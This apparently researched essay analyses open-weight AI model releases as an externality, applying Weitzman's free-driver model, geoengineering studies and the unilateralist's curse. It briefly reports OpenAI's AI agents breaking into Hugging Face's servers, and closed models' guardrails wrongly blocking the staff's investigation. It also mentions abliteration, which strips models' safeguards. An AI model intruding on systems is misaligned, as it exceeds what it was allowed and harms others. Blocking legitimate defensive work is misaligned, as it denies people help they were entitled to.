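# Open-weight release of frontier AI models as an externality and over-provision problem

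## What an open-weight release is and why economists would call it an externality

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer's decision to publish those parameters affects people who had no say in it. Students and small firms gain a capable tool for free, while other people lose money or data when a criminal uses the same tool. Economists call such side effects externalities. Their standard prediction is that people do too much of what harms others if they do not have to pay for the harm, and too little of what benefits others if they are not rewarded for it. Publishing a powerful model can both harm and benefit others, so there is a dispute over whether developers as a group supply too little AI capability or over-provide it, meaning that they supply more than would maximise total welfare because some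 of the harm falls on others.

### Weights, hosted access and open source

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. The weights are stored in very large files, and anyone with those files and enough computing hardware can run the model.

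Most people never handle these files and instead use hosted access, where the model runs on the developer's servers and users send it requests over the internet. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a study of what people need before they can use a released model, describes how hosting lets the provider monitor requests, limit their rate, check who is asking, and block a user at any time. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives an example from Anthropic, whose Claude models are available only in hosted form. Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could have helped to develop biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. A developer can't do any of this with a copy that runs on someone else's machine.

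Hosting a model also has drawbacks. Users sometimes get around the safeguards with clever prompts, and the provider may see sensitive material and can change the model without notice. Someone who downloads a copy can keep their data private, keep using the same version, and retrain the model for a special purpose. One such purpose is to remove the safeguards so that the model stops refusing requests, a procedure known as abliteration. CBS News found more than 8,000 models by searching for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

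People often use "open weight" and "open source" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. Open-source software has public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A fully open-source AI model would also come with its training code and data, so that outsiders could study or repeat the training. Few leading models meet that standard. Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo in December 2026 but kept back the training data and code (International Business Times, *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*, 2026). CBS News describes Kimi as both open-weight and open-source, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) observes that Moonshot itself consistently says "open weight" of K3, whose licence restricts some commercial uses. The difference matters little for externalities, because someone who has a model's weights can use or misuse it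 without the training data.

Developers can also release the weights of a model they first withheld or offered only as a hosted service. In 2019 OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2, citing dangers including spam, and published the weights nine months later. The French company Mistral offered its Large 4 model as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, as the Austrian outlet news.at reported in *Mistral Large 4*. Developers cannot undo such a release, because other people keep copies of the weights.

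### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Chinese companies supply many of the strongest open models. Besides Moonshot, they include Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 is among the open-weight models that Amazon (2026) compared with Ergo. Mistral's documentation labels Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, as open-weight, and Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion. Amazon's list also includes open models from Meta, Nvidia and the American start-up Thinking Machines. Anthropic keeps all its Claude models closed. OpenAI and Google publish some smaller models, such as gpt-oss and Gemma, but not their best, and closed models still lead on most of the tests that Amazon reported. In *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, the industry analysts at RedMonk counted 51% of the 96 models they were tracking in 2026 as open in some fashion. They also found companies switching from open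 to closed, or from closed to open, between versions.

### The cost of training and the cost of release

Training a frontier model, one near the limit of what AI can do, is very expensive. Mistral used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors for Large 4, according to Gerke's *Large 4*. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an H200, an older Nvidia chip, at about $32,000 in early 2025, so 3,800 of those would cost some $120 million. This is only a rough guide to the cost of a training run, because a company can rent processors or reuse them for the next model, and the figure excludes salaries, electricity and failed experiments. At Amazon's 2025 cloud conference, Matt Garman, the head of its cloud business, described open models as a poor return on such spending. According to RedMonk, he thought a company that had spent billions on a model would not give it away. Amazon released Ergo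 at the same conference a year later.

Publishing a model that already exists costs almost nothing by comparison. The developer writes a licence and some documentation and uploads the files. Kimi K3 stores its weights at about four bits each, so the whole model takes up about 1.5 terabytes and fits on a consumer hard drive. Information goods in general have a high cost for the first copy and almost none for each additional one. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) traces this observation to the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, who made it in the 1990s.

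Users pay the further expense of running the model. Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 processors, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Few people own even one, but they can rent access to a model instead. Willison noted that seven companies were already offering access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter in July 2026, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish a model's availability, which a release settles immediately, from its accessibility, which depends on users' money, skill and hardware.

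The cost of training limits how many organisations could release a frontier model. But by the time a developer decides whether to publish one, it has already spent that money, and publishing adds no comparable expense. It may still lose revenue from hosted access. Moonshot and Amazon protect some of that revenue through their licences, which require any business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with them. Mistral likewise requires anyone who wants to offer Large 4 as a service to get a commercial licence.

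### Externalities, public goods and the social planner

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Suppose a criminal uses a downloaded model to write software that locks a hospital's records. The hospital, not the developer, pays for the damage, so the damage is a negative externality of the release. A release can also have positive externalities. When AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with closed models, but the models' guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The staff used Z.ai's open GLM model instead. Z.ai had not published GLM for that purpose, and a company that downloads a free model owes its developer nothing for the help.

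Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves as much of it for everyone else. Model weights are non-rival because the ten-thousandth download of Kimi K3 takes nothing away from the first, although the processors that run the model are rival. A good is non-excludable if nobody can keep others from using it. Hosted access is excludable because the provider can close an account, but published weights are non-excludable in practice. A licence may forbid some uses, but it restrains only people who choose to comply, and RedMonk adds that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights.

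A public good, such as street lighting, is both non-rival and non-excludable. A model that anyone may download comes close to being a public good. Zhang and Zhang classify large language models in general as quasi-public goods because one model can serve millions of people at once until its servers become congested, while its provider can still restrict access. In their terms, a provider that publishes a model gives up most of its power to exclude.

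A public bad has the same structure as a public good, but it harms people instead of benefiting them. If a free model lets anyone find security holes in a widely used email program, every organisation that runs the program faces the danger. One organisation's exposure does nothing to reduce another's, and none of them can opt out. A single open-weight file can be both a public good and the source of a public bad, and the developer cannot publish one without the other.

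To judge whether a private decision is good for everybody, economists compare it with the choice of a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses and picks the option with the best total. Using this comparison doesn't commit anyone to putting a government office in charge of AI. When deciding whether to publish the weights of Kimi K3, Moonshot may consider only the effects on itself, while the planner would add up the effects on Moonshot, its rivals, its users and the victims of its misuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a planner of this kind for open-weight release. The planner credits a release with gains in privacy, competition and ease of inspection, then subtracts the harm and a one-time loss because copies can't be recalled. The result depends on the values assigned to these gains and losses, and Commey has the reader supply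 the value for how bad a catastrophe would be.

### A numerical example

Commey writes a developer's payoff as its profit minus a share of the harm, the share being whatever part of the harm the developer takes into account. A simplified version is enough to show how private and social interests come apart. Let π be what the developer itself gains or loses by publishing instead of keeping the model hosted. Let B be the extra benefit to everyone else, H the extra harm, and χ (chi) the share of that harm which comes back to the developer through lawsuits, lost reputation or its own conscience. Then the developer publishes if

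π − χH > 0,

while society is better off if

π + B − H > 0.

The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, with χ set at 5%. Developer A sells cloud computing, and a free model brings it customers. Developer B relies on subscriptions and would lose some of them if it released a free model.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own gain or loss (π) | +10 | −10 |
| Benefit to others (B) | 30 | 55 |
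| Total harm (H) | 60 | 20 |
| Harm the developer counts (χH) | 3 | 1 |
| Result for the developer (π − χH) | +7, so it publishes | −11, so it does not |
| Result for society (π + B − H) | −20 | +25 |

Developer A publishes a model that leaves the world 20 million worse off, and Developer B holds back one that would have left it 25 million better off. Both calculated correctly and meant no harm, but they left out the gains and losses to other people. The same industry can therefore release too much of one kind of model and too little of another.

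The gap between the social and the private result is B − (1 − χ)H, the benefit that the developer cannot collect minus the harm that it does not count. For developer A the gap is 30 − 57, or −27, and for developer B it is 55 − 19, or +36. A gap does not by itself mean that the developer has made the wrong decision. If A stood to earn 60 from publication instead of 10, the uncounted harm would be the same, but society would gain 30 on balance and the planner would publish too. Anyone who argues that developers release too much therefore has to show that the uncounted harm exceeds the uncounted benefit by enough to change the decision. Making developers answer for all the harm they cause would not be sufficient either. With χ at 100%, A would rightly keep its model hosted, but B would wrongly do the same.

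B and H are differences between what happens with the release and what would happen without it, which makes them hard to estimate. If criminals and honest users could get an equally good model elsewhere next month, A's release adds only a month of harm and a month of benefit.

### Three questions

People who accept this approach still disagree about what it implies for open weights. The broadest question is whether developers, each deciding separately, release too much capability overall. The example is consistent with either answer, and much depends on whether the developers who gain from publishing are also the ones whose models do the most damage.

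Another question is whether AI models resemble other technologies that one party can deploy on behalf of everyone. In most markets, a cautious firm reduces total supply by selling less. But a single open-weight release supplies the whole world, and other developers cannot undo it by holding back their own models. Economists have studied a similar situation in solar geoengineering, where one country could cheaply cool the whole planet by scattering reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. The comparison is useful only to the extent that released weights behave like those particles.

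Nobody can recall published weights. A company that discovers a danger in a model it hosts can shut the model down. If it has already published the weights, it can warn people or release something to help them defend themselves, but it can't remove the copies others have made. That seems a reason to wait and learn more before publishing, though people who would have used the model in the meantime would have to go without it.

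## The case for over-release when developers want different things: the free-driver model and geoengineering

Every country gains if the world burns less coal, but each would prefer the others to do the cutting, so together they cut too little. Economists call this free riding. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, analysed the opposite problem. If a shared good costs almost nothing to produce and people disagree about how much of it they want, whoever wants the most, whom he called the free driver, can supply that amount to everyone. His model is the strongest economic argument that separate decisions can produce too much of something.

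Weitzman was thinking of solar geoengineering, which would put enough particles in the stratosphere to block about 1% of incoming sunlight. He estimated the cost at around $8 billion a year, which a determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford. A country with failing harvests might want a lot of cooling while its neighbours wanted little or none, but the particles would cool them all.

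### The free-driver model

Almost everyone wants more of an ordinary public good and less of an ordinary public bad, but people disagree about how much geoengineering there should be. Weitzman coined the word "gob" for a commodity that can be good or bad, depending on who receives it and how much there is. A free-driver externality arises when a gob reaches everybody and is cheap enough to count as free.

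The model has a number of parties, and party i has a favourite level xᵢ. All of them must live with the same actual level y. A party loses nothing if y equals its favourite, and its loss grows in a straight line as y moves away in either direction. Let θ be the loss for each unit of overshooting and 1 − θ the loss for each unit of undershooting. (Weitzman's own symbol for this weight is λ.) Then

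loss to party i = θ(y − xᵢ) if y is at or above xᵢ,

loss to party i = (1 − θ)(xᵢ − y) if y is below xᵢ.

The graph of this loss is a lopsided V with its kink at xᵢ. Weitzman compares the two kinds of loss to the errors of a criminal court, where convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. He likewise assumes that too much geoengineering is worse than too little, so θ is above one half, though he allows that some scenarios would reverse this. For illustration he sets θ at 3/4, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary, which makes a unit of excess three times as bad as a unit of shortfall.

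Suppose that anyone can add to the level for free and nobody can take anything away. As long as some party wants more, it adds more. The level stops rising only when it reaches the highest favourite:

y = max xᵢ.

This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. The free driver gets exactly what it wants, and everyone who prefers a lower level gets too much. The parties in this model want different things but none has misjudged the facts, unlike in the next section's argument, which is about honest mistakes.

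To find the level that is best for everyone together, add up all the losses and ask what happens if the level rises slightly. Let F(y) be the share of people whose favourite is at or below y. These people already have enough, so each of them loses θ per unit of increase. The remaining share, 1 − F(y), wanted more, and each of them gains 1 − θ. The total loss therefore changes by

θF(y) − (1 − θ)(1 − F(y)) = F(y) − (1 − θ).

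This is negative while F(y) is below 1 − θ, so raising y helps, and positive once F(y) is above it. The best level is therefore the 1 − θ quantile of people's preferred levels. That is the median if θ is 1/2, and the 25th percentile if θ is 3/4, where a quarter of the population has at least as much as it wants. Weitzman proves that a suitable supermajority vote would choose the same level.

### Five parties and one level

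In a hypothetical example, five parties of equal size prefer levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and θ is 3/4. The table shows their total loss at several levels.

| Actual level | Loss from overshooting | Loss from undershooting | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 0 | 22.5 |

The best level is 2, with a total loss of 3.5. Left to themselves, the parties end up at 10, because the fifth party can provide that much alone. This exceeds the other four parties' favourite levels by 9, 8, 7 and 6 units, 30 in all, and at 3/4 per unit they lose 22.5. In this example the group would be better off with none of the good than with 10. This isn't true in general, since a group whose favourites were mostly close to 10 would prefer 10 to nothing.

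The most eager party alone determines the equilibrium, so if the fifth party's favourite level rises from 10 to 20, the equilibrium rises to 20 and the total loss to 52.5. The best level stays at 2 because it depends on how many parties want more and how many want less.

The result can hold even when excess is no worse than shortfall. The best level is 3 when θ is 1/2, and 4 when θ is 1/4, which makes shortfall three times as bad as excess. The fifth party's choice is best for the group only if θ is 1/5 or less. In general, the free driver's choice is best for the group only if θ is no larger than the free driver's share of the population.

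The straight-line losses are a simplification, and Weitzman says he cannot give a strong foundation for assuming that everyone has the same slopes. The exact optimum depends on that assumption, but the equilibrium still exceeds the optimum under some others. If losses grew with the square of the distance and the two directions counted equally, the best level would be the average favourite, which is 4 here, and the equilibrium would still be 10. For AI, the more important assumption is that everyone who has a preference can also act on it. The equilibrium is then the highest favourite, which can never be lower than the best level, so the model cannot produce too little of the good.

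### Whether people want different levels of open capability

Weitzman did not write about AI. Commey lists two earlier game-theoretic studies of open models, one on openness during a research race and one on the timing of releases, and describes neither as a free-driver model. To apply the idea to open weights, we can treat the level y as the capability of the best open model. Everyone shares that level because anyone can download the model and nobody can escape what others do with it. The argument works only if people also disagree about how high the level should be.

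People have disagreed for years about whether to release the most capable models openly. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a study led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gave an early and detailed case for caution. Seger and colleagues accepted that open-source software, and most open-source AI up to then, had done far more good than harm. But they expected that some models in the near future would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They mainly worried that a model might help people without expert training make biological weapons, or help attackers disrupt critical infrastructure. Users could remove an open model's safeguards or retrain it to add dangerous abilities, so safety tests on the original would not establish what altered versions could do. If a developer later issued a corrected version,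 malicious users would have good reason to keep the old one.

Seger and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. They did not want capable models kept closed forever, because a model might become safe to publish once society was more resilient and safeguards had improved. In the meantime, they recommended releasing models in stages and giving researchers and auditors special access. This could provide some of the benefits of openness at less risk. They also doubted that developers would adopt such standards voluntarily and wanted governments to be able to enforce them.

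Similar views are common in 2026. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on how well a developer has demonstrated a model's safety. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says his company has never advocated a ban on open weights. Some employees of the leading companies go further. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that they considered some models too powerful ever to release, which would rule out hosted access as well.

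Other people want more openness. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. According to CBS News, the signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that speculative risks don't justify keeping the most capable models behind paywalls.

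Few of these people are simply for or against open weights. Seger and colleagues favoured publication up to some level of danger, and Amodei's description of harmless open models as a public good implies a similar limit. Open capability is therefore a gob, a good up to some level and a bad beyond it. In the model, these people have different values of xᵢ, and Seger and colleagues expected theirs to rise as defences improved.

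### Who sets the level of the best open model

The assumption that the good is free to provide holds for publishing a model but not for training one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A small company may want the world to have an open model far better than today's best, but it cannot afford to train one.

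A simple change to the model takes account of this. Let kᵢ be the most capable model that developer i can train. The developer will publish up to its favourite level or up to this ceiling, whichever is lower, and the most capable result sets the level for everyone:

y = max over developers of min(xᵢ, kᵢ).

Suppose that, of the five parties, the one that prefers 10 can train only up to 3, the one that prefers 4 can train up to 5, the one that prefers 2 can train up to 12, and the other two cannot train models at all. The first three will then publish 3, 4 and 2, so the level is 4 and the total loss is 6. This is still worse than the minimum of 3.5, but most of the excess is gone because the party that wants the highest level cannot train the most capable models.

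The industry in late 2026 somewhat resembles this model. OpenAI releases open models that are weaker than its best closed ones. AI Frontiers notes that it approved the open model gpt-oss in August 2025 partly because it was behind the closed frontier, and that the stronger GPT-5 came out two days later. Moonshot has released its most powerful open model, Kimi K3. CBS News reports that, by Moonshot's own account, Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

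How much a free driver can release depends on how far developers willing to publish weights are behind the frontier, and that distance depends on what one measures. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says the gap has narrowed considerably, citing a test of practical biological knowledge on which gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model. This was one narrow test in August 2025, and the best models were already within five points of the estimated human expert score, so a large gap was unlikely to show. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the models leading companies keep for internal use are far ahead of open ones and probably pulling further away. danielms discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models, and so has an interest in the conclusion. The two claims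 are compatible if open models have caught up with the closed models on sale while unreleased models have advanced further. In that case, a free driver can publish something close to what customers of the best hosted services already use, but not the models that worry the employees in Mills's report.

Restraint by most developers does little to lower the level. If the party that prefers 2 in the example stops publishing, the level stays at 4 because another party already supplies that much. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Meta widely released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but launched Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3 the same year. Chinese developers are now the default source of open models worldwide, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, an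 American think tank. A cautious company can lower the level only if its own model sets that level, and then only as far as the next most willing developer's best model.

The free-driver argument implies over-release of weights if at least one developer is both willing and able to go beyond the 1 − θ quantile of what everyone affected would want. The more that people fear excess compared with shortfall, the lower that quantile is and the more easily a single developer can exceed it. But the condition may not hold. In Weitzman's model everyone can act, whereas only a few companies can release a frontier model, and their preferred levels reflect their business interests as well as the public's. The Manhattan Institute points out that the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to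 imitate a larger one. If the only party in the example able to train a model preferred a level of 1, the level would be 1, which is below the best level of 2.

### The size of the excess in a climate simulation

The five-party example shows how a free driver can cause a loss, but its numbers are invented. *Quantifying Non-cooperative Climate Engineering* (Emmerling and Tavoni, 2017) estimates the size of the effect for geoengineering using WITCH, a computer model that joins the world economy, its energy supply and the climate. The model divides the world into 13 regions and runs in five-year steps to the end of the century. Emmerling and Tavoni assumed that geoengineering would become available in 2050. They compared four cases, in which the regions either cooperated to maximise global welfare or each pursued their own interest, with or without geoengineering.

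| | Geoengineering unavailable | Geoengineering available |
|---|---|---|
| Regions cooperate | 2.8°C of warming by 2100, 0.6% loss of output | 2.4°C, 0.6% loss |
| Regions act separately | 3.5°C, 2.8% loss | 1.1°C, 3.2% loss |

When the regions acted separately, they put 19.1 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere, eight times the 2.4 million they put there when they cooperated. India, the rest of South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa released nearly all of the 19.1 million tonnes, because they stood to suffer most from heat. They gained at the expense of the other regions. The planet as a whole was much cooler but poorer, because the side effects of the particles outweighed the benefits of lower temperatures.

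The welfare result depends on how harmful those side effects are, and Emmerling and Tavoni call them "profoundly uncertain". They assumed a loss proportional to consumption and then varied its size. Deployment fell as the assumed side effects grew, but South Asian regions deployed in every version. The model left out retaliation by the losers.

In a simpler mathematical version of the model, all countries are identical, yet they still overdo geoengineering. They do so because each country counts only the side effects on itself, much as a developer in the previous section counted only 5% of the harm from its model. Disagreement can't be the cause, because identical countries want the same thing. When geoengineering is nearly free, the ratio of actual to ideal deployment grows almost in proportion to the number of countries. If there are no side effects, there is no excess. The simulation therefore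 combines two causes of over-provision, and both could operate among AI developers. A developer may want more open capability than most people do, and it may also ignore harm to others that would change its mind if it had to pay for it.

The growth with the number of countries applies less directly to open models. Particles from several countries add up, but ten equally capable open models provide no higher level of capability than one. An additional developer raises that level only if it is willing and able to release a more capable model than any other developer. The factor of eight comes from estimates of climate damage, so it doesn't indicate how large an excess of open AI might be.

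### Why cooling the planet takes more than money

Many have objected that unilateral geoengineering is less likely than its price suggests. The legal scholar Parson (2013), in *Climate Engineering in Global Climate Governance*, argues that people who imagine rogue billionaires or terrorist groups changing the climate consider only the money. A lasting change would require continuous delivery of large amounts of material. Parson estimates that one or two hundred transport aircraft in continuous operation could cool the Earth by 1–2°C within a few years. The fleet would need airports and supply bases, which are hard to conceal and easy to attack. A country acting against the wishes of others would need territory, international standing and enough military force to protect the operation. Parson concludes that probably fewer than a dozen powers could do it alone, and that opposition from other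 powerful states would reduce the number further. He still regards a dozen as enough to destabilise international relations.

Others go further than Parson. Horton (2011), in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism*, expects international pressures to push countries towards cooperation, and Halstead (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, also considers the risk of unilateral deployment overstated. By contrast, Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, argue that many states and even some non-state actors could afford to spray particles, and that international law would hardly restrain them. The question remains unsettled, and the Center for Climate and Security (2025) describes deployment as far from imminent.

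Parson's objection is much weaker when applied to open weights. A developer needs to publish a model only once and has no continuing operation to defend. Bombing an airfield would end a geoengineering programme, but shutting down Moonshot today would not delete the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. Cost is also less of an obstacle, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while geoengineering would cost about $8 billion every year.

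The number of capable parties may be similar in AI and geoengineering. Section 1 named nine companies that publish weights, although not all of them publish their best models, and Parson's estimate for geoengineering was somewhat under a dozen states. The main limit on who can be a free driver in geoengineering is the ability to resist other states, but AI companies need no army or standing in world politics. They are limited by their ability to train a strong model. Several of them compete in the same country, so even a government that wanted to act as a gatekeeper would have to deal with more than one.

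The two cases also differ in how much time outsiders have to respond. Other countries could see a geoengineering fleet at work and would have years to respond. They can also see an open release, because the developer announces it, but by then people are already downloading the files. The political pressure that Parson expects would therefore have to come before publication, from a government with authority over the company.

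### Countermeasures and the missing threat

Weitzman's equilibrium also depends on nobody being able to reverse what the free driver does, and he assumed that counteracting geoengineering would be difficult. If others could reverse it freely, he writes, the result would be anarchy with no defined outcome. *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2018) examines what would happen if countries could counteract geoengineering. A country that objected to the cooling might release a strong greenhouse gas to warm the planet again, or spray a substance that neutralises the particles.

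Their basic model has two countries, one of which wants more cooling than the other. Each pays for its own intervention, and the cost rises with the square of the amount. If the countries can only cool and their preferences are far enough apart, the one that wants more cooling acts alone and the other has to put up with the result, as in Weitzman's model. Under their estimates of costs and climate damage, this happens when preferred temperatures differ by only about 0.8°C.

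When the second country can warm the planet, the free-driver outcome no longer holds. The second country cancels some of the cooling, the first responds with more, and they continue until further escalation becomes too expensive. Heyen and colleagues call this a climate clash. In an example using their formulas and illustrative values, one country wants 3.2°C of cooling and the other wants 0.8°C. Without countermeasures, the first cools the planet by about 2.1°C. With them, it cools by 3.2°C while the other warms by 1.6°C, leaving 1.6°C of net cooling. This is close to the 1.8°C that would be best for the two together, but once the cost of the contest is included, their combined loss is almost twice what it was without countermeasures, and both are worse off.

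The prospect of such a contest can make the free driver willing to negotiate. Without countermeasures, it never accepts a moratorium, and it agrees to set the level of geoengineering jointly only if the disagreement is moderate. When countermeasures are possible, it always prefers joint control to a contest, and it accepts a moratorium if the disagreement is large enough. But the other country may refuse joint control, and a moratorium can leave the two countries worse off in total than if the free driver had acted alone, because it prevents useful cooling as well as excessive cooling.

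Open weights have no equivalent of counter-geoengineering, because nobody can publish a model that makes existing ones less capable. Defenders can still reduce the harm from a given level of capability by repairing software and detecting attacks, which may lead people to accept a higher level. Weitzman's assumption that others cannot reverse the free driver's choice thus fits AI models better than it fits geoengineering, where the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two even if nobody intervenes. Opponents of a release cannot remove the published capability, or threaten to remove it to make a willing developer negotiate, so they have to rely on other pressure, such as laws or the loss of business.

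Another result from Heyen and colleagues points towards too little open-weight release. When their two countries want similar amounts of cooling, both contribute, but each leaves part of the expense to the other, and total cooling falls somewhat short of the best level. Something comparable could happen with open models because training is costly. Several companies might all want a good open model, for instance to build products on, while each waits for another to train and publish it. Over-release of the free-driver kind is most likely where a developer has already trained a model for its own reasons and wants a much higher level of open capability than other people do.

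## The case for over-release when developers mean well: the unilateralist's curse

The free-driver argument depends on people wanting different amounts of open capability. Over-release can also happen when developers all want what is best for the world but disagree about what that is. If several developers could publish a dangerous model and each relies on its own judgment, the one that most underestimates the danger will decide for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

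One of their examples is again geoengineering. Twenty countries can each cool the planet, and nineteen conclude that doing so would be a mistake. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. It may be as public-spirited and competent as the rest, but among twenty separate estimates, one is likely to be much too optimistic.

### The model

Suppose each of N agents could start an initiative whose true value to everyone is V. The initiative is worth starting if V is positive and harmful if V is negative. Nobody knows V, but each agent has an estimate equal to V plus a random error. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. One agent is enough to start the initiative, and it makes no difference which one does.

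Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. If V is negative, an agent correctly holds back whenever its error is below −V, which has probability F(−V). All N agents hold back with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times, so

probability that someone acts = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Bostrom and colleagues work this out for V = −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.84, so a single agent goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. The probability that at least one agent goes ahead is 50% with four agents, 58% with five and 82% with ten, even though no agent has become less careful. The average of their estimates becomes more accurate as N grows, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise.

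Having more agents helps when the initiative is good. If V is +1, a lone agent wrongly holds back 16% of the time. Five agents block the initiative only if all of them are too pessimistic at once, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. Almost all of the group's mistakes therefore come from going ahead when it shouldn't.

The result depends on how large the harm is compared with people's uncertainty about it. At V = −3, the probability that at least one of five agents goes ahead is less than 1%, because an error that large is rare. But if V is −10 and the standard deviation of the errors is also 10, the probability is 58% again.

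### The winner's curse and a higher threshold

Bostrom and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose an item is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows exactly how much. The bidder with the highest estimate wins and has probably paid too much. Experienced bidders protect themselves by working out what the item is probably worth if their estimate turns out to be the highest, and so bid less than that estimate.

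An agent that could start an initiative can reason in a similar way. Its decision changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, so it should suppose that all the others have decided against the initiative and consider whether it still looks worthwhile. In practice, the agent acts only if its estimate is above some threshold T instead of above zero. The best threshold is the one that gives the highest average value of

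V × [1 − F(T − V)ᴺ]

over all the values that V might have. In their example, V itself follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors. The best threshold is 0 for one agent, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

With four agents and a threshold of 1, an initiative with V = −1 goes ahead 9% of the time instead of 50%. However, one with V = +1 fails to happen 6% of the time, whereas it almost always went ahead under the lower threshold. Averaged over every possible V, a lone agent in this example gains 0.28, four agents who each act on any positive estimate gain 0.23, and four who use the higher threshold gain 0.33. Someone who knew V exactly would gain 0.40. Several independent judges therefore do worse than one only if each ignores the others.

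The correction is hard to apply because its users have to know roughly how many others could act, agree on what was likely before anyone looked at the evidence, and trust the others to use the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often do this, and note that the value of a real initiative can seldom be expressed as a single number. They also propose simpler rules, such as a majority vote, which would require developers to accept the group's decision.

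### What one actor can set off

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four had decided to keep it secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* believed this secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite, without public scrutiny. They pieced the mechanism together and published it in 1979, accepting that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the weapon. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake. The case also shows how easy it is to undercount the agents, because someone counting only the governments that held the secret would have missed the magazine, which worked it out for itself.

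Their clearest example of a bad outcome is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In 1859 the country had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have brought some in. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two from England and reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin wanted some hunting and a reminder of home, so he doesn't quite fit a model in which everyone acts for the common good. But the rabbits, like published weights, multiplied without further effort from the person who released them, and he could not call them back.

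Fear of someone else can also lead a well-meaning person to act alone. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormously powerful explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and thereby started Britain's project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar effect for a race to build artificial general intelligence, in which the actors most afraid of a careless rival have the most reason to hurry. The paper treats this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different, because in the model of Bostrom and colleagues an agent that expects more harm is less likely to act.

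### Who counts as an agent

For open weights, an agent is anyone who has a model at the relevant level of capability and could publish it. This includes companies that have decided not to publish, such as Anthropic, because the formula covers everyone who could act. It also includes an employee or a thief with access to the files, who could publish them without anyone's permission.

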